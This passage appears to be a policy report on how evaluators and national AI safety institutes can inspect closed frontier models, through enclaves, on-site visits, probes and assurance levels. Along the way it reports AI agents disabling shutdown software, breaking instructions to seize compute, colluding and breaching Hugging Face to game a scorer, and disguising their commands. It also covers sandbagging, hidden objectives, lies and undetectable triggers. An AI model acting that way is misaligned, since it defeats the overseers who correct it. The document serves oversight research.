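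Tests of open-weight models can still suggest what to look for in closed ones. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and found it safer than earlier versions. But the model could disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In another test, it stopped a second AI agent to free up computing power, although its instructions forbade this. InternetUA compares this to an OpenAI research model that violated its instructions by breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet to pay for a programming task. An institute has good reason to try similar tests on closed models, but it cannot assume they will misbehave at the same rate.

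An open-weight model might resemble a closed one more closely if its developers trained it on the closed model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi may behave like Claude in some ways, but an institute would still need access to Claude to compare the two and find out which. Distillation also would not copy the filters that Anthropic runs outside the model.

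Methods developed on open-weight models carry over to closed models much better than results do. Prompts, graders and simulated networks work with any model, and Japan AISI's own testing software has been free to use since September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). Staff who have learned to read activations or fine-tune a large model can start sooner if a developer ever grants them deeper access. They would have to retrain their probes, because activations mean different things in different models, but they would already know how. An institute can also hide a dangerous behaviour in an open-weight model and have a second team look for it using only prompts. If that team often misses it, the institute should be cautious when tests through a closed model's API find nothing dangerous.

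Open-weight models also provide a minimum estimate of what attackers can already do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Anyone with that much money and some skill could do the same, and no developer can revoke their access. An institute can tell its government this without access to a closed model.

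If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, a country has roughly that long to prepare after a closed model shows a new ability and before open-weight models match it. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3's single complete run of The Last Ones came about three months after Mythos Preview's first, so a government should not count on having seven months.

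## Inspection on the developer's terms: secure enclaves, on-site visits and remote tools

Institute staff who have practised on open-weight models know how to read activations and fine-tune a model, but a closed model's weights stay on its developer's machines. To study a closed model's internals, an institute has to send its methods or its staff to the developer.

The simplest alternative would be a copy of the weights, but there is little sign that any foreign institute has one. As far as public accounts show, none of South Korea's, Singapore's or Britain's agreements with developers promises weights or white-box access. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. The co-authors include staff of Google and of Singapore's institute, who would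 probably have heard of such a case. The paper adds, however, that some evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, usually because they have close ties to the developer, for example as employees.

If a foreign institute is among them, it is probably Britain's. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's note by Whittaker, mentions "developer-provided deep system access" in connection with the British institute in 2025. That phrase could mean access to anything from word probabilities to the model's weights.

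Developers have a precedent for their caution. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. Each of the three designs below is meant to give evaluators some of what they would learn from the weights without a similar leak.

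### An API that returns more than text

The developer can add functions to its ordinary API. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model recognises tests without saying so. The institute sends 1,000 prompts that look like tests and 1,000 that look like ordinary use, and names the layers whose activations it wants. The developer's server runs the model and returns those activations along with the replies. The institute trains a probe on most of the data and checks it on the rest.

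The volume of activation data can be a problem. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, each token produces a million values, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. If each prompt and its reply came to 1,000 tokens, a set of 2,000 prompts would produce 4 terabytes. An institute would do better to ask for a few layers, or to upload a finished probe and have the server return only the probe's scores.

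Fine-tuning could work similarly. The institute would upload its training examples, the developer would check them and train a separate copy of the model, and the institute would query that copy until the developer deleted it. Hurel and colleagues recommend doing this in a sandbox isolated from the developer's other systems, with API functions limited to the agreed task and passwords that expire automatically.

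The developer has to trust the institute not to train an imitation of the model on its answers, and to keep its login details secure. Attackers also target evaluators, such as the American organisation METR. In March 2026 they stole an API key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. The stolen key worked only for public models, and a key to an unreleased model's activations would have been worth far more.

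The institute has to trust the developer even more. The developer receives the institute's prompts as plain text, so it can read them and train on them. The institute also can't tell whether the activations came from the model it asked about or from an earlier version that behaves better. It can catch some faults in fine-tuning by adding a few dozen invented facts to the training examples and then testing the new copy on them. If the copy answers correctly, the developer did train a model on those examples, though perhaps not the right one.

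### A secure enclave

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. An institute could send its test to the enclave, the developer could send its model, and neither would see what the other had sent.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip also signs a report containing a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Before sending anything, both sides compare these hashes with those of the software they agreed to use, a check called attestation. Attestation is most useful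 if the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, because then anyone can rebuild it and confirm the hash.

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both read a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave is running it, send in their balances, and learn only who has more money.

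A model evaluation is harder because the programs may be secret too. The developer may not want to show all the code that runs its model, and the institute may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

An evaluation then goes as follows:

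1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that fits.
4. Each side uploads the real thing, together with its partly blacked-out code.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

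PySyft, a software package from the non-profit OpenMined, manages these steps.

#### The pilots

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff of Britain's institute and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small experiment on an NVIDIA H100 chip, in which Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The test was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, so the pilot protected no real secrets.

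In the 2026 pilots, Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model, and two evaluators tested it separately. AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff graded the replies. Singapore's institute used private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the work for Google on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

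Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, but the figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and they do not report measuring it in the pilots. They do not publish the model's scores or the cost. AVERI's test ran on a single H100, which would cost $72 for a full day at $3 an hour. The staff almost certainly cost more than the hardware, because Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

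Singapore's institute used the same design as an American evaluator, which is encouraging for other small institutes. But in these pilots the enclave hid the questions and did not expose the model's internals. Both evaluators sent prompts and read replies, as API customers do. An institute could in principle submit code that trains a probe on the activations inside the enclave and releases only the probe's accuracy. The developer would have to approve the code, and would probably refuse to let raw activations out.

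#### What the enclave leaves to trust

The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer will not work together to cheat the users. In the 2026 pilots, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues concede that this requires more trust in Google. Google also found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build includes private signing keys.

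Because of these gaps, AVERI and Singapore's institute still relied partly on Google's word, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. The gaps don't suggest that Google read the prompts. An institute could ask to use another company's cloud, but the developer would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

A developer could also put a model in the enclave that differs from the one it sells. The attestation shows which software ran, but it cannot show that the weights match those behind the public service. To check this, the institute could send some disposable prompts to the enclave and, after launch, statistically compare the replies with those from the public API.

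Keeping the prompts secret also disadvantages the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review them for signs of theft, but a developer that cannot read the prompts has much less to review. It also cannot fix a weakness unless the institute chooses to describe it.

Model size is a more immediate limit. The H100 in AVERI's test has 80 GB of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of many machines. Until they do, enclaves of this kind will probably be limited to models smaller than the largest ones, which institutes most want to inspect.

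### Working at the developer's offices

On-site visits avoid most of these technical problems. The evaluator and the company first agree on the questions and on what the evaluator may publish. The evaluator's staff then work on the company's premises, where they request data, run experiments and interview employees. They show the company a draft, the company removes what it considers confidential, and the evaluator publishes the rest.

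The company has to trust the visitors not to disclose anything else they learn, and the visitors have to trust that the company has shown them the relevant records. Two investigations from 2026 show how this works.

#### The review of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. The researchers had seven questions, including what the agents did, how they worked together and why they joined the attack. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

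OpenAI planned for two days on site at the end of July. It invited the researchers back for two more in early August, after they questioned in their first report how it had put the data together. They wrote in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set during two further days in mid-August. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning.

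The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' plan. On the third visit they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually a leading organiser.

They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An API customer could not have discovered any of this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

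OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some figures. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

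Other weaknesses were unrelated to redaction. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also showed an agent disguising the command it was running. The disguises were all small in scale, but they mean that a developer's records can mislead an inspector even when the developer hands them over in good faith.

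METR also disclosed its own incentives. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they write that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A government institute that relies on invitations would face the same pressure.

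#### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's next investigation was longer and focused more on the company than on any one model. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This took roughly eight times as much staff time as the three researchers spent at OpenAI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

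METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation used Anthropic's version of a public index of AI ability and gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4 times.

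Readers can judge those figures, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because competitors could learn much of how to do the same from a description of how a company speeds up its research.

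METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to make that case.

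#### Embedded evaluators

Developers have begun to make such visits routine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

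On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

An evaluator who works alongside employees for months can notice a document that nobody thought to mention, which is much harder on a two-day visit. A longer stay therefore makes concealment harder but not impossible, because the company still decides which systems the evaluator can open.

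### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to put the risks of all these arrangements on one scale. They published their framework in May 2026 for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total.

Google sponsored the project. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists one member from Google, another from Google DeepMind, and others from evaluators such as METR and Irregular. The DeepMind member and a member from AVERI also co-wrote the enclave paper. RUSI says the framework does not necessarily represent Google's views.

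The matrix has a row for each of eight kinds of access and a column for each of eight security risks. A "high" rating means the access is a main way of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm significantly easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of the ratings. A dash means the matrix has no rating for that pair.

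| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
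| See the developer's test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model is the most dangerous. They also stress that nearly every kind is vulnerable to stolen login details and to accounts left open after an evaluation ends. METR's stolen key is an example of the first. Familiar remedies for these two risks include hardware security keys, access that expires on a fixed date, and a checklist for closing accounts.

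The row for reading internals is less helpful to an institute that wants to negotiate, because it combines activations with weights, and only a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. An institute that asks for activations from three layers could therefore get a "high" rating for theft that mostly reflects the risk of sharing weights. It should ask the developer to rate activations and weights separately.

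The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and want to check against real incidents. The matrix also counts only the risks of granting access, and leaves out the harm the public might suffer if evaluators miss a danger. That omission suits a company in Google's position, which has models to protect and sells the cloud service used in the enclave pilots. The report argues for more outside evaluation, and several of its security measures would protect evaluators too. But a developer could quote the matrix alone to justify refusing almost any request for access.

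### Could foreign civil servants get the same terms?

Hurel and colleagues considered access for evaluation companies and independent researchers but excluded government regulators. The embedded evaluators named above are all private organisations. Giving access to a civil servant from another country would raise questions that neither the matrix nor these agreements were designed to address.

Britain's institute has come closest, through its evaluation of Claude Mythos and its work with Anthropic on transcripts after the July incident. But there is no public sign that it has staff embedded at any developer.

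Nationality is the most obvious obstacle, since the export order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commercial rivalry may be just as serious. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, and it wants its evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company. A foreign institute would own no shares, but its government might be paying for a competing model. South Korea's institute, for example, also evaluates models for the country's programme to build its own. A developer could reasonably ask that visiting evaluators have no part in such a programme.

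Civil servants also have duties that a non-profit's staff do not. If they found that a model could help someone attack the power grid, they would have to tell their ministers, perhaps before the developer had agreed. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators should have to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. A government institute would need a contract that lets it warn its government at the same time. It might also have to explain to its parliament why a company had edited its findings, and freedom of information laws could require it to release notes that the company considers secret.

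On-site visits strain the developer's capacity more than the institute's. Most institutes could spare two or three people for eleven weeks, but no company is likely to host ten national teams in the weeks before a release. The members of the international network could send one joint team or rely on an evaluator that already works on site. METR is a partner of Britain's institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. But METR cannot pass on what a developer has told it to redact, so governments would learn little more than the public does. Governments could ask developers to let METR show the redacted evidence to a few named officials under the same confidentiality terms.

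A foreign institute may find an enclave easier to obtain than a visit, because its staff never enter the building and the developer doesn't have to trust them with anything they could carry home. Singapore's institute has already used an enclave on the same basis as AVERI. For an on-site visit, an institute should at least ask for what METR had at Anthropic, the right to disclose that the company had removed evidence and to say whether the conclusions depended on it.

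## An experiment on how far data and compute can replace access

Site visits, enclaves and access to activations all take a lot of effort to arrange. If an institute could learn as much by sending more queries through an ordinary API, it could use its bargaining power for something else. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether this is possible by varying how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had to analyse the results. Cen and Alur had argued two years earlier that auditors need at least black-box access but often don't need to see everything.

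### How the experiment works

The auditor in this experiment is a probe, a small neural network that learns a task from labelled examples. To detect lies, the researchers trained probes on a language model's replies, each labelled honest or a lie, and then tested them on replies about new statements. Probes with black-box access received only text, while others also received word probabilities, or activations from the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between its input and its output. The researchers trained probes on many combinations of access, data and computing power. They used combinations that did equally well to work out how much of one resource could replace another.

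The score for two of the three tasks is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0. A score of 0.90 means the probe ranks one pair in ten incorrectly.

"Computing power" in this experiment means only the size of the probe, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 parameters. Even the largest probe is tiny compared with a language model, so the experiment does not show what an institute could gain by spending heavily on AI agents that search for jailbreaks.

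### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that each make a yes-or-no decision from five numbers. One of the numbers marks which of two groups a case belongs to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes", from 4 to 100 queries.

Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. These figures come from the best of 64 runs for each combination, so an institute that trained a single probe should expect somewhat larger errors.

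The result makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. With four queries, two per group, each group's observed rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Activations provide more information about those four queries but do not increase their number.

Comparing how often a chatbot refuses requests in Korean and in English is the same kind of measurement. For this comparison, an institute should probably ask the developer for free credits and a higher rate limit before asking for activations.

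### Falsified responses

Suppose an auditor asks what a model decides about one loan applicant, and the developer returns the model's decision about a different applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. The substitute was always a similar case with the opposite decision, and the model was about equally confident in both decisions.

A probe given only the decision had an AUROC of about 0.50, whether it had one query per model or 1,400. Without information about the model, the decision alone gave no basis for rating a false "yes" as less plausible than a true "no". Adding the model's raw score, which shows how confident it was, raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which applicant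 the model was actually evaluating. More queries helped only when the probe was given more than the decision, and only up to about 100 per model.

Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69, and the result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose the nearest case with the opposite decision and ignored confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. The simulated developer also handed over the substitute's real activations. A developer that invented activations to match the original query might be harder to catch, although faking several consistent layers is harder than flipping an answer.

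The 0.50 does not carry over directly to chatbots, because a paragraph that answered a different question would usually look wrong, while a yes or no contains too little information to show the mismatch. A closer parallel is a developer that gives testers a safer version of its model than customers get. Every reply would be plausible, so sending more queries through the testers' account would not expose the swap unless the testers used a statistical test to check which model they were querying.

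### Lies by four language models

The lie-detection task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a separate instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. For example, a model instructed to deceive was asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city and replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The dataset includes only statements that the model had classified correctly under neutral prompts, so its wrong answers are lies rather than mistakes.

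The table shows the largest probe's average AUROC over 64 runs. The hidden layer is the one nearest the output, and probes given it were also given the text and the word probabilities.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
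| Gemma 3 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

A probe given 3,000 transcripts without internals scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, it scored 0.98. The 0.90 relied on word probabilities, which count as grey-box access, and the probe scored 0.86 with text alone. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

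Access has a small lead only because of Qwen. Without Qwen, the large dataset leads, with an average of 0.910 against 0.905 for the hidden layer. On Mistral, the extra transcripts clearly helped more than the hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues warn that a rule about access based on one model may not suit another.

The experiment also makes output-only auditing look weaker than it is. The probe received the text as compressed word counts, so it had no means of checking whether Bishkek is a city. An auditor with an encyclopaedia could catch most of these lies without training a probe. The 3,000 transcripts also covered only about 300 different statements, and a more varied set might have helped more. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

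### Lies of a kind the probe has not seen

A real institute would not know in advance how a model might lie, so Goyal and colleagues took the probes trained on instructed lies and tested them on three other kinds. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says no. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character, for example by claiming to be selfish.

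With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on the new kinds. On the deliberately wrong choices, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Among the new kinds, they did best on false self-descriptions, scoring about 0.81 for Llama, perhaps because some of those prompts also tell the model to lie.

More data or access sometimes lowered scores. For probes that could see hidden layers, going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. On the deliberately wrong choices, Llama's score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with full access. This is probably because a probe with more detail learns the peculiarities of the lies it trained on. In this case, it may partly have learned to detect that a model is following an instruction to deceive.

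Other researchers have run into the same problem. Anthropic trained detectors on half of a collection of lie types and got an AUROC of about 0.95 on those types, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. Asking a larger model to judge the replies often worked better. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that detectors based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models merely told to. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well.

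Variety in the training data may help. Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe on several kinds of lie in Llama, and it scored about 0.92 on other kinds once they left out false denials of knowledge. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved detection by only 0.03, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could have improved it by 0.11. They recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception worries it most and build a probe for that.

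Even a detector with a good AUROC may not be accurate enough to act on. Al Zami and colleagues set their detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, and none of the six caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Suppose an institute screens 10,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. At those rates, a detector would catch 47 of the lies and wrongly flag 99 honest replies. Staff would have to check the 146 flagged replies by some other method, and would still miss 53 lies.

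False denials of knowledge look like the best case for access to internals, because a lie and an honest answer can have identical wording. In 190 of the Llama replies, the model wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." It did know in 78 of them, but the text alone cannot show which. Al Zami and colleagues built a detector from activations that could separate the lies from the honest answers on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

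But Liars' Bench found out what each model knew by asking the same questions under neutral prompts, which an API customer can do too. This works as long as the model contradicts itself, so it would miss a model that denied knowing the answer in every setting.

### Finding a hidden objective

Lie detection judges a given reply, but an institute may not know what it is looking for. In 2025 Anthropic tested this harder problem by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues point out that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

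This is evidence that access can make the difference, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team, whose members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the winning teams had both.

Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents in place of people, which allowed many attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. When software ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The extra computing power helped a great deal, but the agents already had deep access, and their tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals were key to winning.

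Sheshadri and colleagues got a different result with a wider range of models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the models' internals, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text rather than as a conversation.

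Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On the models where they helped most, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that often failed to follow up on useful clues from the tools. A better investigator might have gained more from access to internals.

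These results are more compatible than they look. AuditBench gave its investigator no way to search the training data, which was one of the keys to success in Anthropic's game. AuditBench's best output-only tools also need more than a normal chat window. One tool writes the beginning of the model's reply, and another gets the model to write the user's next message, in which it may reveal what it saw in training. A commercial API may not allow either, but an institute could reasonably ask for both because neither exposes the weights.

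A model's written reasoning is also worth asking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and set an AI auditor to find them. Audits that used only a model's outputs succeeded much more often when the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (correlation 0.79). An institute using an API that hides the reasoning would not see those mentions.

### What more testing can replace

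More queries can make up for limited access when an auditor is estimating averages over ordinary cases, such as the selection rates in Cen and Alur's hiring example, but rare behaviour can take too many queries for this to be practical. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that the number of random prompts an auditor needs to find a hidden trigger grows in proportion to the trigger's rarity. If the auditor can inspect the model's internals and they carry a usable signal of the danger, the number of samples needed depends on the signal's strength and the precision required, not on the trigger's rarity.

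An institute can do better than random sampling if it guesses well, which is how the tools in AuditBench improved on ordinary chat. But the same theoretical work shows that someone who trains a model can hide a trigger behind a secret code, much as encryption hides a message, so that no auditor with realistic computing power could find it even with unlimited queries. This worst case requires deliberate sabotage, and the proof does not show that any developer has done it.

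More testing through the same account also cannot establish that the answers are genuine or replace a search of the training data, and it does not reliably expose a model that hides its abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that, in a 2025 exercise on that last problem, output-only methods largely failed and the promising methods needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

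Where internals help, an institute may need only a small amount of data from them. For each reply, Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over all the words and compressed the result to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer for 3,000 replies takes up about 1.5 megabytes, whereas the raw activations from every layer of a large model could fill several terabytes. A developer would presumably grant the smaller request more readily, because the compressed averages reveal much less about how the model works.

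The institute would still have to choose its training examples well, since a probe trained only on instructed lies may miss the ones that matter. It can collect some other kinds of lies through the API by putting a model under pressure and comparing its answers with those it gives to neutral questions. It can also practise on open-weight models, as Goyal and colleagues did. But all four of their language models are far less capable than the current frontier, and nobody has yet published a similar estimate of how far data and compute can replace access to a closed frontier model. An institute that negotiates with a developer could propose measuring this, starting with a single layer and a few hundred transcripts.

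## Proposed assurance levels, and the claims each kind of access supports

After testing a model, an institute has to tell its government how much confidence to place in the results. A minister who reads that a model "passed" cannot tell whether the testers spent four days with a customer account or three months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how sure the auditor is of a conclusion, good or bad, so an auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

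### The four levels

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Several versions through an API, with written reasoning, word probabilities and a switch for the filters | Grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, samples of training logs and data | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Tamper-evident logs across the company, inspection of weights and deployment settings |
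| Access to the company | Written assurances, a few interviews | Safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision | Full access for several independent teams, inspections at short notice |
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Years | Continuous |
| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |
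| Can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

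An AAL-1 auditor has found no glaring problems but takes most of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the auditor can examine anything, and the conclusion is "highly likely to be true". AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat if it can. Some of its methods, such as surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, resemble those used in arms control. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that such audits might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

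The higher levels cover a whole company, because a developer whose public model is safe may be running a more dangerous one internally. An AAL-1 conclusion provides little evidence about anything except the system the auditor tested.

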